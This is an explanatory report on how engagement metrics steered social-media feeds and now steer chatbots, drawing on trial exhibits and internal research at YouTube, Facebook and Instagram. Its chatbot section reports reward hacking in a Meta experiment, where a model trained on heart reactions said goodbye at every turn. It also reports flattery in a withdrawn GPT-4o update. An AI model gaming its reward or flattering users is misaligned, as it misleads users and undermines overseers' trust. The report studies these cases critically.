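# Why Known Harms of Engagement Optimization Persist and Whether Chatbots Repeat It

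## How an engagement metric steers a feed or a chatbot

Engagement optimization means adjusting a digital product so that people use it more. Social media companies apply it to the feed, the scrolling list of posts users see when they open the app. Software orders the posts by how likely the user is to react to them, and engineers keep the design changes that bring people back. The companies' own researchers have recorded harms from this, but the companies have largely kept the engagement metrics that guide the work. Chatbot companies now track several of the same metrics. These metrics come to affect which post appears first, or what tone a chatbot takes, mostly through routine engineering.

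An engagement metric measures how much people use a product. Some metrics measure activity on a single post, such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and viewing time in seconds. Others measure one person's use of the product, such as minutes per day or the number of sessions (separate visits). Daily active users (DAU) is the number of people who open the product on a given day, so someone who checks one message counts the same as someone who scrolls for three hours. Retention, or the return rate, is the share of users who come back after a period each company chooses, such as a day, a week or a month. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, counted a new user of Meta's chatbot as retained if that person was active between days 8 and 14 after first use.

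### How a metric becomes a target

Saying that a platform "maximizes" a metric can mean several things. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms to distinguish four levels at which a metric can be the goal.

| Where the target sits | Usual period | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
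| Goal of the company or a team | Set by management | DAU, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal, measured against a holdout | 6–12 months | Change in DAU, views or content quality |
| Decision to launch a feature | 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or content quality |
| Ranking score | Every time the feed loads | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

Most daily decisions are made at the launch level, using A/B tests. The company randomly assigns users to either the current version or the new one and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. Engineers usually choose beforehand which metric they will judge the change by. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) describes this metric as a measure of user behavior, such as clicks or sessions per user,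 that is "assumed to correlate with the quality of the service". The test measures the behavior very precisely but doesn't check whether that assumption is true.

The length of a test also matters, because some effects appear slowly. To measure them, a company can keep a random group of users, called a holdout, off a change for months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case from YouTube, which lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Three weeks later watch time was down by 0.5%, and a two-week launch test would have recorded only a loss. By three months, watch time had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group.

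A change that improves one metric can worsen another, so companies add guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen by more than a set amount. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives the example of a test that aims to raise minutes of music played, with podcast minutes as the guardrail, so that music listening does not grow by displacing podcasts. Because both metrics count listening, this kind of guardrail protects one kind of use from another but does not measure whether the listening benefited anyone.

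Someone also has to decide how much loss is tolerable. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes that a central review board set both the acceptable loss and the threshold for blocking a launch. Other designs are looser. In *AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that run experiments on a commercial recommender system, a change that crosses a guardrail goes to human review and can still go ahead if its gain is large enough. This weighs the gain only against harms that someone measures, so even a large harm is left out if nobody measures it.

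Decisions to launch a change can depend on very small differences in engagement. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on six changes to the ranking of Instagram's feed. Meta approved one of them because it increased sessions by 0.066%. That gain had disappeared about eight weeks later, after engineers had retuned the rest of the system around the change. Sessions were again the main measure in a later live comparison for five of the six changes. The Meta engineers regard sessions as the best available proxy for daily use and the measure hardest to inflate by reshuffling posts. However, Meta also launched a change that cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%, because it raised a measure of users' interest in posts from accounts they do not follow.

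### The ranking score

Meta says Facebook orders its feed in four steps. The system gathers the posts a user could see, collects thousands of signals about the posts and the user, makes predictions from those signals, and combines the predictions into one score for each post, which it uses to sort them. More than 100 prediction models contribute to the score. Most of the models Meta lists predict actions, such as commenting, sharing or watching a video, but some predict how a user would answer a survey asking whether a post was "worth your time".

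Leaving refinements aside, the combining step is a sum:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Each probability is the predicted chance that the user will take a certain action on the post, and its weight sets how much that action counts. Chen and colleagues give this formula for Instagram, where an automated search adjusts the weights through live experiments to raise a few chosen company metrics. The feed code that X (2026) published uses a formula of the same form, with negative weights on the chance that the user will block or mute the author or report the post.

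An invented example shows how much a feed's ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 3%. If both weights are 1, post A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and post B scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so A ranks first. If a comment instead counts 30 times as much as a like, a large gap of the general kind Facebook adopted in 2018, post A scores 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 and post B scores 0.04 + 0.90 = 0.94. B now ranks first, although the posts and the user's inclinations are the same. The two posts tie at a comment weight of 3, and B ranks first at any higher weight.

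The formula doesn't account for why someone comments, so if post B draws comments by making people angry, it gets the same credit as a post that draws congratulations. A company can correct for this only by adding another prediction. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the user will report post B, no chance that the user will report post A, and a report has a weight of −60. Post B then falls to 0.34 and A is back on top, but anger that doesn't lead to a report still doesn't lower B's score.

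A weighted sum also lets one action substitute for another at a fixed rate. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) calls this property engagement fungibility. The weights that X published in 2023 were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. At those rates, an extra 27 percentage points of like probability make up for one lost point of reply probability, so a post can rise on one-click reactions even when few people are expected to reply. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0 but kept the sum. When Li and Gao ran the new weights in a simulation of X's feed, the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources did not change measurably. The substitution follows from the arithmetic, but the simulation result depends on how well the simulated users resemble real ones.

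On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer would like a post and how often that viewer had liked posts in the past. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post itself.

### How training and testing shape a chatbot

A chatbot writes each answer instead of sorting existing posts, so a company steers it by changing the model. One way is preference training, which adjusts a language model toward answers that people, or a model of people, rate higher. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals can cover accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the result much as the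 weights do in a feed. Han and colleagues built one such signal from the heart emoji that users can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot, though only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The Meta team trained a separate model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on that prediction, with values of zero, 0.1 and 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. The team had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on the first day were more likely to be active in the second week, although this correlation does not show that the hearts caused anyone to return.

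Training produces candidates, and an A/B test can then choose among them. Suppose a company tests three versions of a chatbot that differ slightly in warmth, length and readiness to contradict the user, and keeps the one whose users most often come back the next day. If people return more to the version that flatters them, the company will keep that version, though no one asked for flattery and the team may have looked only at the return rate. Over many updates, such small differences can add up. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that runs this kind of loop on a chatbot's prompt, its standing instructions. AI agents write candidate prompts in about an hour, at an average cost of $66. The system tests them on real users for about 48 hours and keeps the one with the largest gain in next-day return, after excluding candidates that do worse on separate checks for safety and sycophancy, a chatbot's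 tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), every model update goes through an A/B test whose main measures are how regularly people use the chatbot and how much they use it when they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in its small tests, and the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery had done well on these measures. Safeguards like the sycophancy check in *SAGE* catch only faults that someone thought to test for.

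### Goodhart's law and what people would endorse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Good answers may get more hearts when nobody is trying to collect hearts. But training a chatbot to earn hearts also rewards anything else that earns them, so hearts become a less reliable sign of a good answer.

The Meta experiment is a clear case of what engineers call reward hacking, in which a score improves but the thing it was meant to measure does not. Users often give a heart when ending a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts earned 28% more of them than the baseline version, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72%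 to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The version with the lighter weight earned 9.7% more hearts, with a 4% drop in helpfulness and no repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues noticed the problem because the goodbyes were obviously absurd, and they could limit it by lowering the weight. A habit that pleased users and also kept them talking would have been much harder to notice, since it would have raised the other metrics as well.

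A metric can drift even when the model hasn't learned to game it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people change what they ask a chatbot based on the answers they have received. If users stop making difficult requests and make only routine ones, the measured success rate rises even though the answers haven't improved.

These cases reflect a difference between what people do and what they would endorse on reflection. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues) that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that learning people's long-term preferences and aspirations requires data other than engagement, such as surveys. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025),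 participants chose the values by which software should reorder their feeds, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement-based one. Stated choices are not necessarily a better guide to what people want, though, because participants may choose values they aspire to and soon find the resulting feed boring.

Return rates are harder to dismiss than clicks as a rough guide to value. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, UC Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray argues that someone who keeps coming back to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that people spend more time on things that matter to them. His argument is fair, but it is weakest for people who return out of a habit they would like to break, because their visits count the same as everyone else's.

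## Social feeds adopt time spent, then interactions, as targets, 2012–2018

Between 2012 and 2018, YouTube changed its main target from views to hours watched. Facebook had set goals for time spent, then rebuilt its feed around a weighted count of reactions, comments and reshares. Exhibits and testimony from trials in 2026 add detail on what executives asked of their teams.

### YouTube's billion hours

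Until early 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favored videos likely to get a view. This rewarded misleading titles and suggestive preview images, because a click counted even if the viewer left seconds later. In a post that year, YouTube said it now favored videos that lengthened the whole visit, including time spent on whatever the person watched afterward. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and said it also gave its partners more chances to earn money.

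Clicks immediately fell by nearly 20%, partly because people watched each video for longer, and some executives and video makers objected, according to ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use*. YouTube kept the change and set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, dates the goal to 2013. People watched a little over 4 billion hours a month in 2012, or about 130 million a day, so the goal required roughly a sevenfold increase. Optimistic forecasts reached only 400 million hours a day. YouTube met the goal on time. In *You know what’s cool?*, Goodrow, its vice president of engineering, called watch time a better way than views to tell whether someone really enjoyed a video.

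Watch time was probably a better target than clicks, since viewers who feel cheated by a title tend to leave. But it does not distinguish an hour that someone enjoyed from one they had meant to spend asleep.

Cristos Goodrow defended the goal in February 2026 before a Los Angeles jury, which later found YouTube and Meta liable in a young woman's lawsuit over social media addiction. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports his testimony that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people value, and that he would see endless scrolling as a failure of its recommendations. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors company documents that treated engagement as a priority, and told them that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because YouTube had equated time with value in 2012, so a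 team that raised watch time could sincerely believe it was serving viewers.

### Time-spent goals at Facebook and Instagram

Facebook also presented time spent as a measure of success, telling investors on its July 2016 earnings call that time per person had grown by double-digit percentages in a year across Facebook, Instagram and Messenger (Facebook, 2016). Time spent was also an internal target. In a December 2015 email, Zuckerberg listed goals of raising time spent by 12% over three years and by 10% on Instagram between 2016 and 2021, according to Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’ to keep underage users off its platforms*.

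Meta cared most about the time teenagers spent. A 2016 survey of young people found that Snapchat, a disappearing-message app, had become more popular than Instagram (West Hawaii Today, 2024). That November, a Meta employee wrote to executives that the "overall company goal is total teen time spent" and that participating teams should put at least 50% more staff on projects for teenagers. Four states made the email an exhibit in their 2026 trial against Meta in Oakland (The Next Web, *‘The young ones are the best ones’*).

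School districts suing Meta and other platforms also cite an internal analysis in their *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). It estimated the lifetime value of a user who joined Facebook at 13 at about $350, more than for those who joined later in their teens, because users who joined at 13 stayed longest. Joshua Simons, a former research scientist at Meta, testified that the company gave bonuses to teams that significantly raised engagement, including time spent and frequency of visits. The lawyers selected this evidence to support their case, but most of it comes from the company's own documents or sworn testimony.

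Some goals concerned children too young to have an account. Instagram required users to be at least 13, yet a 2015 document estimated that 30% of Americans aged 10 to 12 used it, and another document set a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on the app. When Lanier confronted him with these documents, Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email from more than ten years earlier, WYSU (2026) reports.

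In a deposition shown to jurors in a New Mexico trial, Zuckerberg called time spent "one of the major engagement goals" and said the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). In Los Angeles he described a conscious decision to pursue usefulness instead. Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) reports that he also defended a "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable.

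It is less clear how fully the company gave up time spent as a goal. The Instagram target in the 2015 email ran until 2021, well past the date Zuckerberg gave, although the email does not prove that anyone kept to the plan. *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for nearly 15 years and has since sued it, said managers often framed growth goals as "maximizing engagement, opens per day, and time spent". She did not say which years she meant.

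By then, industry insiders were publicly criticizing these goals. Tristan Harris, one of the best known, had left his job as an ethicist at Google and founded the Center for Humane Technology to address concerns about social media and smartphone addiction. In the fall of 2018, Facebook employees proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, and suggested Harris as an outside expert. Others worried that he would recommend changes that product teams would not make, Duffy reports in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*. Facebook never carried out the audit. A Meta spokesperson said the company did other research on the subject, which informed later parental controls and default settings for teenagers.

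### The change to meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favor posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and relatives. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, warned publishers in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that many would lose readers and that posts people rarely commented on could lose the most. He told CNN that the company was "slightly overvaluing" time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions.

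Zuckerberg gave users' well-being as the reason. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he said he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall. In the last quarter of 2017, before the new ranking began, people were already spending 50 million fewer hours a day on Facebook, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Download*. Fortune (2018) put the drop at roughly 5% and attributed it to changes in the feed. Revenue for the quarter still rose 47% from a year earlier, to $12.97 billion, so Facebook could give up some time spent without immediately losing income.

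The company had another reason that it publicized less. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, which is based on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Employees feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts by ordinary people. One employee expressed both motives in a training video, speaking of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

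The new target, meaningful social interactions (MSI), was a points total. Facebook used it to judge the feed's success and ranked posts to raise it. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports the interaction weights from an internal note of December 2017.

| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as love, haha or angry | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
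| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values, except 30 for the RSVP. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's six-word insult could therefore earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the base value of a like.

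Facebook gave reactions more weight than likes even before MSI. It began doing so about a year after introducing them because it considered a reaction a stronger sign of interest, according to Digital Trends. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook counted a reaction as five likes to reflect a greater emotional impression. The launch weights were the same for an angry face and a heart.

Facebook's staff had a little over a month to work out the rest of the scale. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The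 weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback got people to post again. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

MSI was still a count of activity, even though Facebook had presented it as a way to improve well-being. It counted comments, whether kind or angry, instead of minutes.

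Later decisions confirm that Facebook wanted meaningful social interactions (MSI) to increase activity. In April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer helped increase sessions and that better ranking of public content would do more.

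The change did what the business needed. Internal tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz describes an internal note that recorded more time spent looking at the feed and higher revenue. Both could be true, because the feed is only one part of Facebook.

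### A test with ranking almost off

A month after the announcement, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) revealed the test, and Social Media Today gives the results. Engagement dropped significantly, people hid 50% more posts, and posts from Facebook groups rose to the top. Facebook earned more from these users because they scrolled further to find something interesting and so passed more ads.

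The increase in hidden posts suggests that ranking had been filtering out many posts people did not want. The extra revenue would have given Facebook a reason to leave ranking off if it cared only about short-term ad income. Keeping ranking on makes more sense if the company expected less engaged users to visit less in the future.

The test does not show how MSI compares with other ways of ranking, because it compared MSI with a feed that had almost no ranking. Users had also chosen their friends, pages and groups while software was sorting the posts they saw. Social Media Today suggests that they would eventually have unfollowed the noisiest sources, but doubts that many would welcome the work.

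### What publishers and researchers reported

Many publishers lost readers, as Mosseri had warned. Comscore, a firm that measures web traffic, found that in the first half of 2018 BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% from the previous six months, ABC News's 12% and Breitbart's 46%. LittleThings, a site of cheerful stories aimed at women, closed at the end of February after its unpaid traffic from Facebook fell 75%, according to *Facebook Friends?*. Facebook had said it would show less of this material, so the losses alone are not evidence against the change. The more serious complaint concerned which posts still did well.

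In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that Facebook's new ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions" and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an interest in complaining, but Peretti was criticizing a post that had done well.

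In November 2018 a Facebook researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments below were more negative, and that a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites showed the same correlation. Negative comments did not necessarily cause the clicks, since a provocative article may attract both. Either way, a publisher looking for traffic would learn to write provocative articles. The researcher compared the result to feeding users fast food and wrote that the financial incentives did not appear "aligned with our mission". Repeated surveys that summer had also found that many users thought their feeds had become worse.

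Political parties described the same incentive to Facebook researchers, who reported on it in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own tone, but the complaints came from several countries and match what the point system rewarded.

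The evidence on reshares is stronger because Facebook tested a remedy. Its researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". They traced part of the problem to a component called downstream MSI, which ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or reshare it. Early tests showed that reducing this component for civic and health information helped limit the spread of false content.

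### Facebook's defense and its corrections

Facebook disputed that the change had made society angrier. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He was right about the history, but the researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for divisive posts. That can be true even if the divisions are much older.

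Another spokesperson told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed already factored in likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had run three tests of it before launch. The company could also point to an internal memo that found posts shared by close connections more trustworthy, and more meaningful to users, than posts from distant acquaintances. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, argued that people will exploit any optimization to some extent, which is why Facebook employed a team to find and limit the damage.

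In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced downstream MSI for civic and health information to correct some of the metric's side effects. Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider reduction but would not launch it if it lowered MSI by a material amount.

The weights on reactions changed more slowly. In December 2019 all reactions still counted the same, although an employee pointed out that month that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. By September 2020 Facebook had cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and planned to cut it to zero around the start of October. In July, staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so concern for the company's reputation influenced the final number. Facebook also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Cutting the points for angry reactions did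 not affect angry comments, which still counted as comments.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predictions of whether someone would comment on or share political content. It had begun the wider effort to show less politics in response to user surveys, after criticism of its role in the protests that led to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Backstrom said the company had decided that the drawbacks of relying on engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

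## What company researchers found and what managers decided, 2017–2021

While Facebook's feed team was adjusting the points for comments and angry reactions, other researchers at the company were asking users whether they could control their use of Facebook and how it made them feel. Some also tested remedies. Those tests are especially useful because they measured how a change affected users as well as visits or revenue.

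Most of the evidence comes from two collections of documents. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the first to Congress and news organizations in 2021. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from two research centers at Harvard, counts 19 studies of teenagers' health in that collection, with 70 recommendations. A catalogue from New York University lists 31 internal studies. School districts obtained the second collection by suing Meta. Their lawyers quote from it in Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the brief that contains the $350 estimate for users who joined at 13. The lawyers chose the quotations, many only part of a sentence, to persuade a judge to let the case reach a jury. The quotations are good evidence of what Meta employees wrote, but weaker evidence of what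 whole studies found.

### Surveys of problematic use

In the summer of 2017, a data science intern posted a note on Facebook's internal network titled "Have we made people addicted to Facebook?" The intern's team had surveyed 1,300 users and built a model from the answers. The team concluded that nearly 200,000 people, a tiny share of Facebook's users, could be called addicted. The intern asked to discuss the findings with Adam Mosseri, who then ran the feed. Mosseri later testified that he "can't meet with every intern that reaches out".

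In a much larger study in 2018, researchers surveyed 20,000 Facebook users in the United States and matched their answers to data on their activity on the site in the previous month. They judged that 55% had mild "problematic use", the company's term for what outsiders often call addiction, and that 3.1% had severe problematic use. Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, received the results. Zuckerberg acknowledged in his deposition that 3% of billions of people is "millions of people".

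Meta published research that described 3.1% "as an upper bound" on problematic use, and left out the 55% figure, which included milder problems. The districts' lawyers call the "upper bound" description false. The disagreement is partly about how severe a problem must be to count. A definition that covers more than half of all users probably includes many people who merely wish they scrolled less, and a researcher could reasonably leave them out. But "upper bound" implied that the true figure could not be higher, even though the company's own data included a far larger group with milder problems.

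The next survey, in 2019, made that wording harder to defend. Researchers rewrote the questions to follow the format of mental health scales, put them to 42,000 people in several countries, and found that 12.5% had problematic use. To count, a person had to report two things "very often" or "all the time": a lack of control or feelings of guilt over using Facebook, and harm to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Another 11% reported harm very often but lacked control only sometimes. The increase from 3.1% a year earlier shows how much the estimate depends on the method, not that the problem quadrupled, since both the questions and the countries had changed. According to Lieff Cabraser, Meta never published the second result.

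At the end of 2019, a Facebook researcher interviewed 24 people with problematic use. They blamed autoplaying videos, notifications and the urge to see who had liked a post. Most had deleted the app or deactivated their account at least once, but none had found a complete solution.

The company did little with these findings. According to an internal document, at the end of 2019 Meta "defunded" its efforts to give people more control. In March 2020 its only "proof point" on the subject was a display of how long users had spent on the app, and staff had discovered that it counted the time incorrectly. They considered removing the display but kept it, partly because removing it without a replacement would have damaged Meta's credibility with outside mental health groups.

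A senior Instagram researcher had gone further and recommended, in a work plan, that the company tell people how the product affected them. The lawyers write that Meta did not follow the recommendation. The brief dates the work plan to 2017 in one place and to about the end of 2019 in another, so the brief's chronology needs checking.

### What Instagram's users reported

Instagram surveyed 30,000 users in May 2019 and again in October about bad experiences on the app. Teenagers reported significantly more bad experiences than adults in 11 of the 18 problem areas covered. In a separate survey of 2,503 people aged 13 to 17, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves.

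Some of the most alarming figures from the teenage survey are easy to misread because they are percentages of teenagers who already had a feeling, not of all teenagers. Of those who had felt unattractive, 41% traced the feeling to Instagram. Of those who had wanted to kill themselves, 6% traced that desire to Instagram. The figures also depend on people knowing where a feeling began, which is hard for anyone. Still, the surveys gave Instagram a good idea of which problems to test, and negative comparison with other people came up repeatedly.

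In 2021 Instagram asked 237,923 users about bad experiences in a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), and 51.6% reported having had one in the previous seven days. Asking about a single week reduces memory errors. However, the total combines minor and serious experiences, and the survey had no comparison group of people who were not using Instagram. That August, according to the *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, Zuckerberg turned down a request for more investment in work on addiction, self-harm and bullying because staffing was "too constrained".

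Like Meta, TikTok and Snap collected such evidence. The districts' brief quotes a TikTok document that described compulsive use as "rampant" and linked it to "a slew of negative mental effects". A Snap document described people with a "Snapchat addiction" whose lives had no room for anything else. These short extracts do not explain how either company reached its conclusion. The Meta record is much fuller, so most of what can be learned about how managers weighed research against use comes from Meta.

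### Project Daisy

Instagram had a specific remedy for one problem, social comparison. Under a plan called Project Daisy, only the person who posted would see how many likes a post received. The company announced the test in 2019. It hoped to make posting less stressful, especially for teenagers, and to improve its reputation by signaling that it "cares about wellbeing".

Staff tested the change most extensively on Instagram, and they tested it on Facebook only in Australia. The Harvard paper gives the results with confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true effects.

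| Metric | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% ± 0.9 | −0.23% ± 2.29 |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% ± 0.19 | −0.29% ± 0.27 |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% ± 0.30 | −0.43% ± 0.31 |
| Share of feed ads clicked | −0.61% ± 0.32 | −0.20% ± 0.27 |

Instagram's revenue loss was just large enough to distinguish from chance, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. Facebook's revenue estimate was so imprecise that the test would have missed a 1% loss. Time spent also fell by 0.29%, according to a document in the districts' brief.

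Staff disagreed about how much Daisy helped users. In the tests, teenagers and other users compared likes less often, and the drop was statistically significant. Some employees considered Daisy one of the best-supported things Instagram could do for well-being. The research team tentatively recommended a launch on Instagram but called the case "a judgment call", and it gave weight to the enthusiasm of policy makers, journalists and academics. Daisy also had a drawback for users, some of whom relied on like counts to find good posts. One person in the study would scroll past a meme with few likes but might stop to read one with a hundred thousand.

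The team recommended dropping the project for Facebook because likes were "not a top concern for people" there. That was true of older users, whose worries about likes hardly changed. Teenagers on Facebook responded much as they did on Instagram, but they made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, so the overall average hid most of the benefit to them.

The company planned to launch Daisy on Instagram on March 3, 2020. Instead, managers considered whether to launch it with more research and some adjustments or block it for failing to meet commercial targets. Zuckerberg saw "something nice about not quantifying" likes but doubted that a full launch would be positive. An internal message described Daisy as "pretty negative to FB metrics".

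Instagram finally released hidden counts in May 2021 as an optional setting. The company said publicly that some people had found them beneficial and others had found them annoying. This accurately described the user research but left out revenue and time spent. Only 0.72% of users chose the setting after launch, and 3.48% of young users did between January 2023 and March 2025. A member of Meta's safety staff complained that the standard for improvements in well-being was "set too high to be achievable".

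The figures for ad clicks came from two weeks in December, so they could show only what happened when people first stopped seeing the numbers. The test can't show whether people would have adapted and the lost activity would have returned after six months or a year.

### Project Mercury

Surveys can show that heavy users feel worse, but not whether the app is the cause. In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment to test this, in which it would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them. The survey company Nielsen would help, and researchers would combine questionnaires with activity logs and data from participants' phones. The researchers considered the design better than those in published studies.

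Sources disagree on Mercury's date because the project ran across two years. The design was ready in 2019, and the slides with the pilot results date from September 2020. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes Mercury as a 2020 project.

In the pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project. Its recorded reason was that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' reports.

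That objection has some merit. People in such a study know whether they have quit, and someone who has read that Facebook is bad for mental health may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. Random assignment does not remove this problem, though it does rule out the possibility that happier people had chosen to leave.

Some employees doubted that expectations could fully explain the effect. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked whether the company could really claim that it was "all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". A third worried that if bad results leaked after Meta had withheld them, it would "look like tobacco companies doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

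Meta's spokesman Andy Stone gave a similar reason in 2025. According to TechSpot, he said that the company abandoned the study because its method was flawed, not because of its conclusions, and that the plaintiffs were taking documents out of context. A flawed pilot is a good reason to redesign a study, for instance by asking people beforehand what they expect or by measuring something other than their own reports. The quoted documents describe ending the project but not redesigning it, which makes his explanation less convincing but does not disprove it.

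The result also calls for caution because the lawyers quote neither the number of people in the pilot nor the size of the improvements, and a week is short. But it is consistent with an outside experiment that Meta staff summarized in December 2020, which found that a month away from Facebook improved people's reported well-being.

That same month, the US Senate asked Facebook whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. Facebook answered "No" to both questions. The districts' lawyers call this a lie and cite Mercury. However, the quoted summary of the pilot refers to people who stopped using Facebook, not to teenage girls in particular. Instagram's 2019 surveys of teenagers are more relevant to the questions, and the company did not mention them in the quoted answers.

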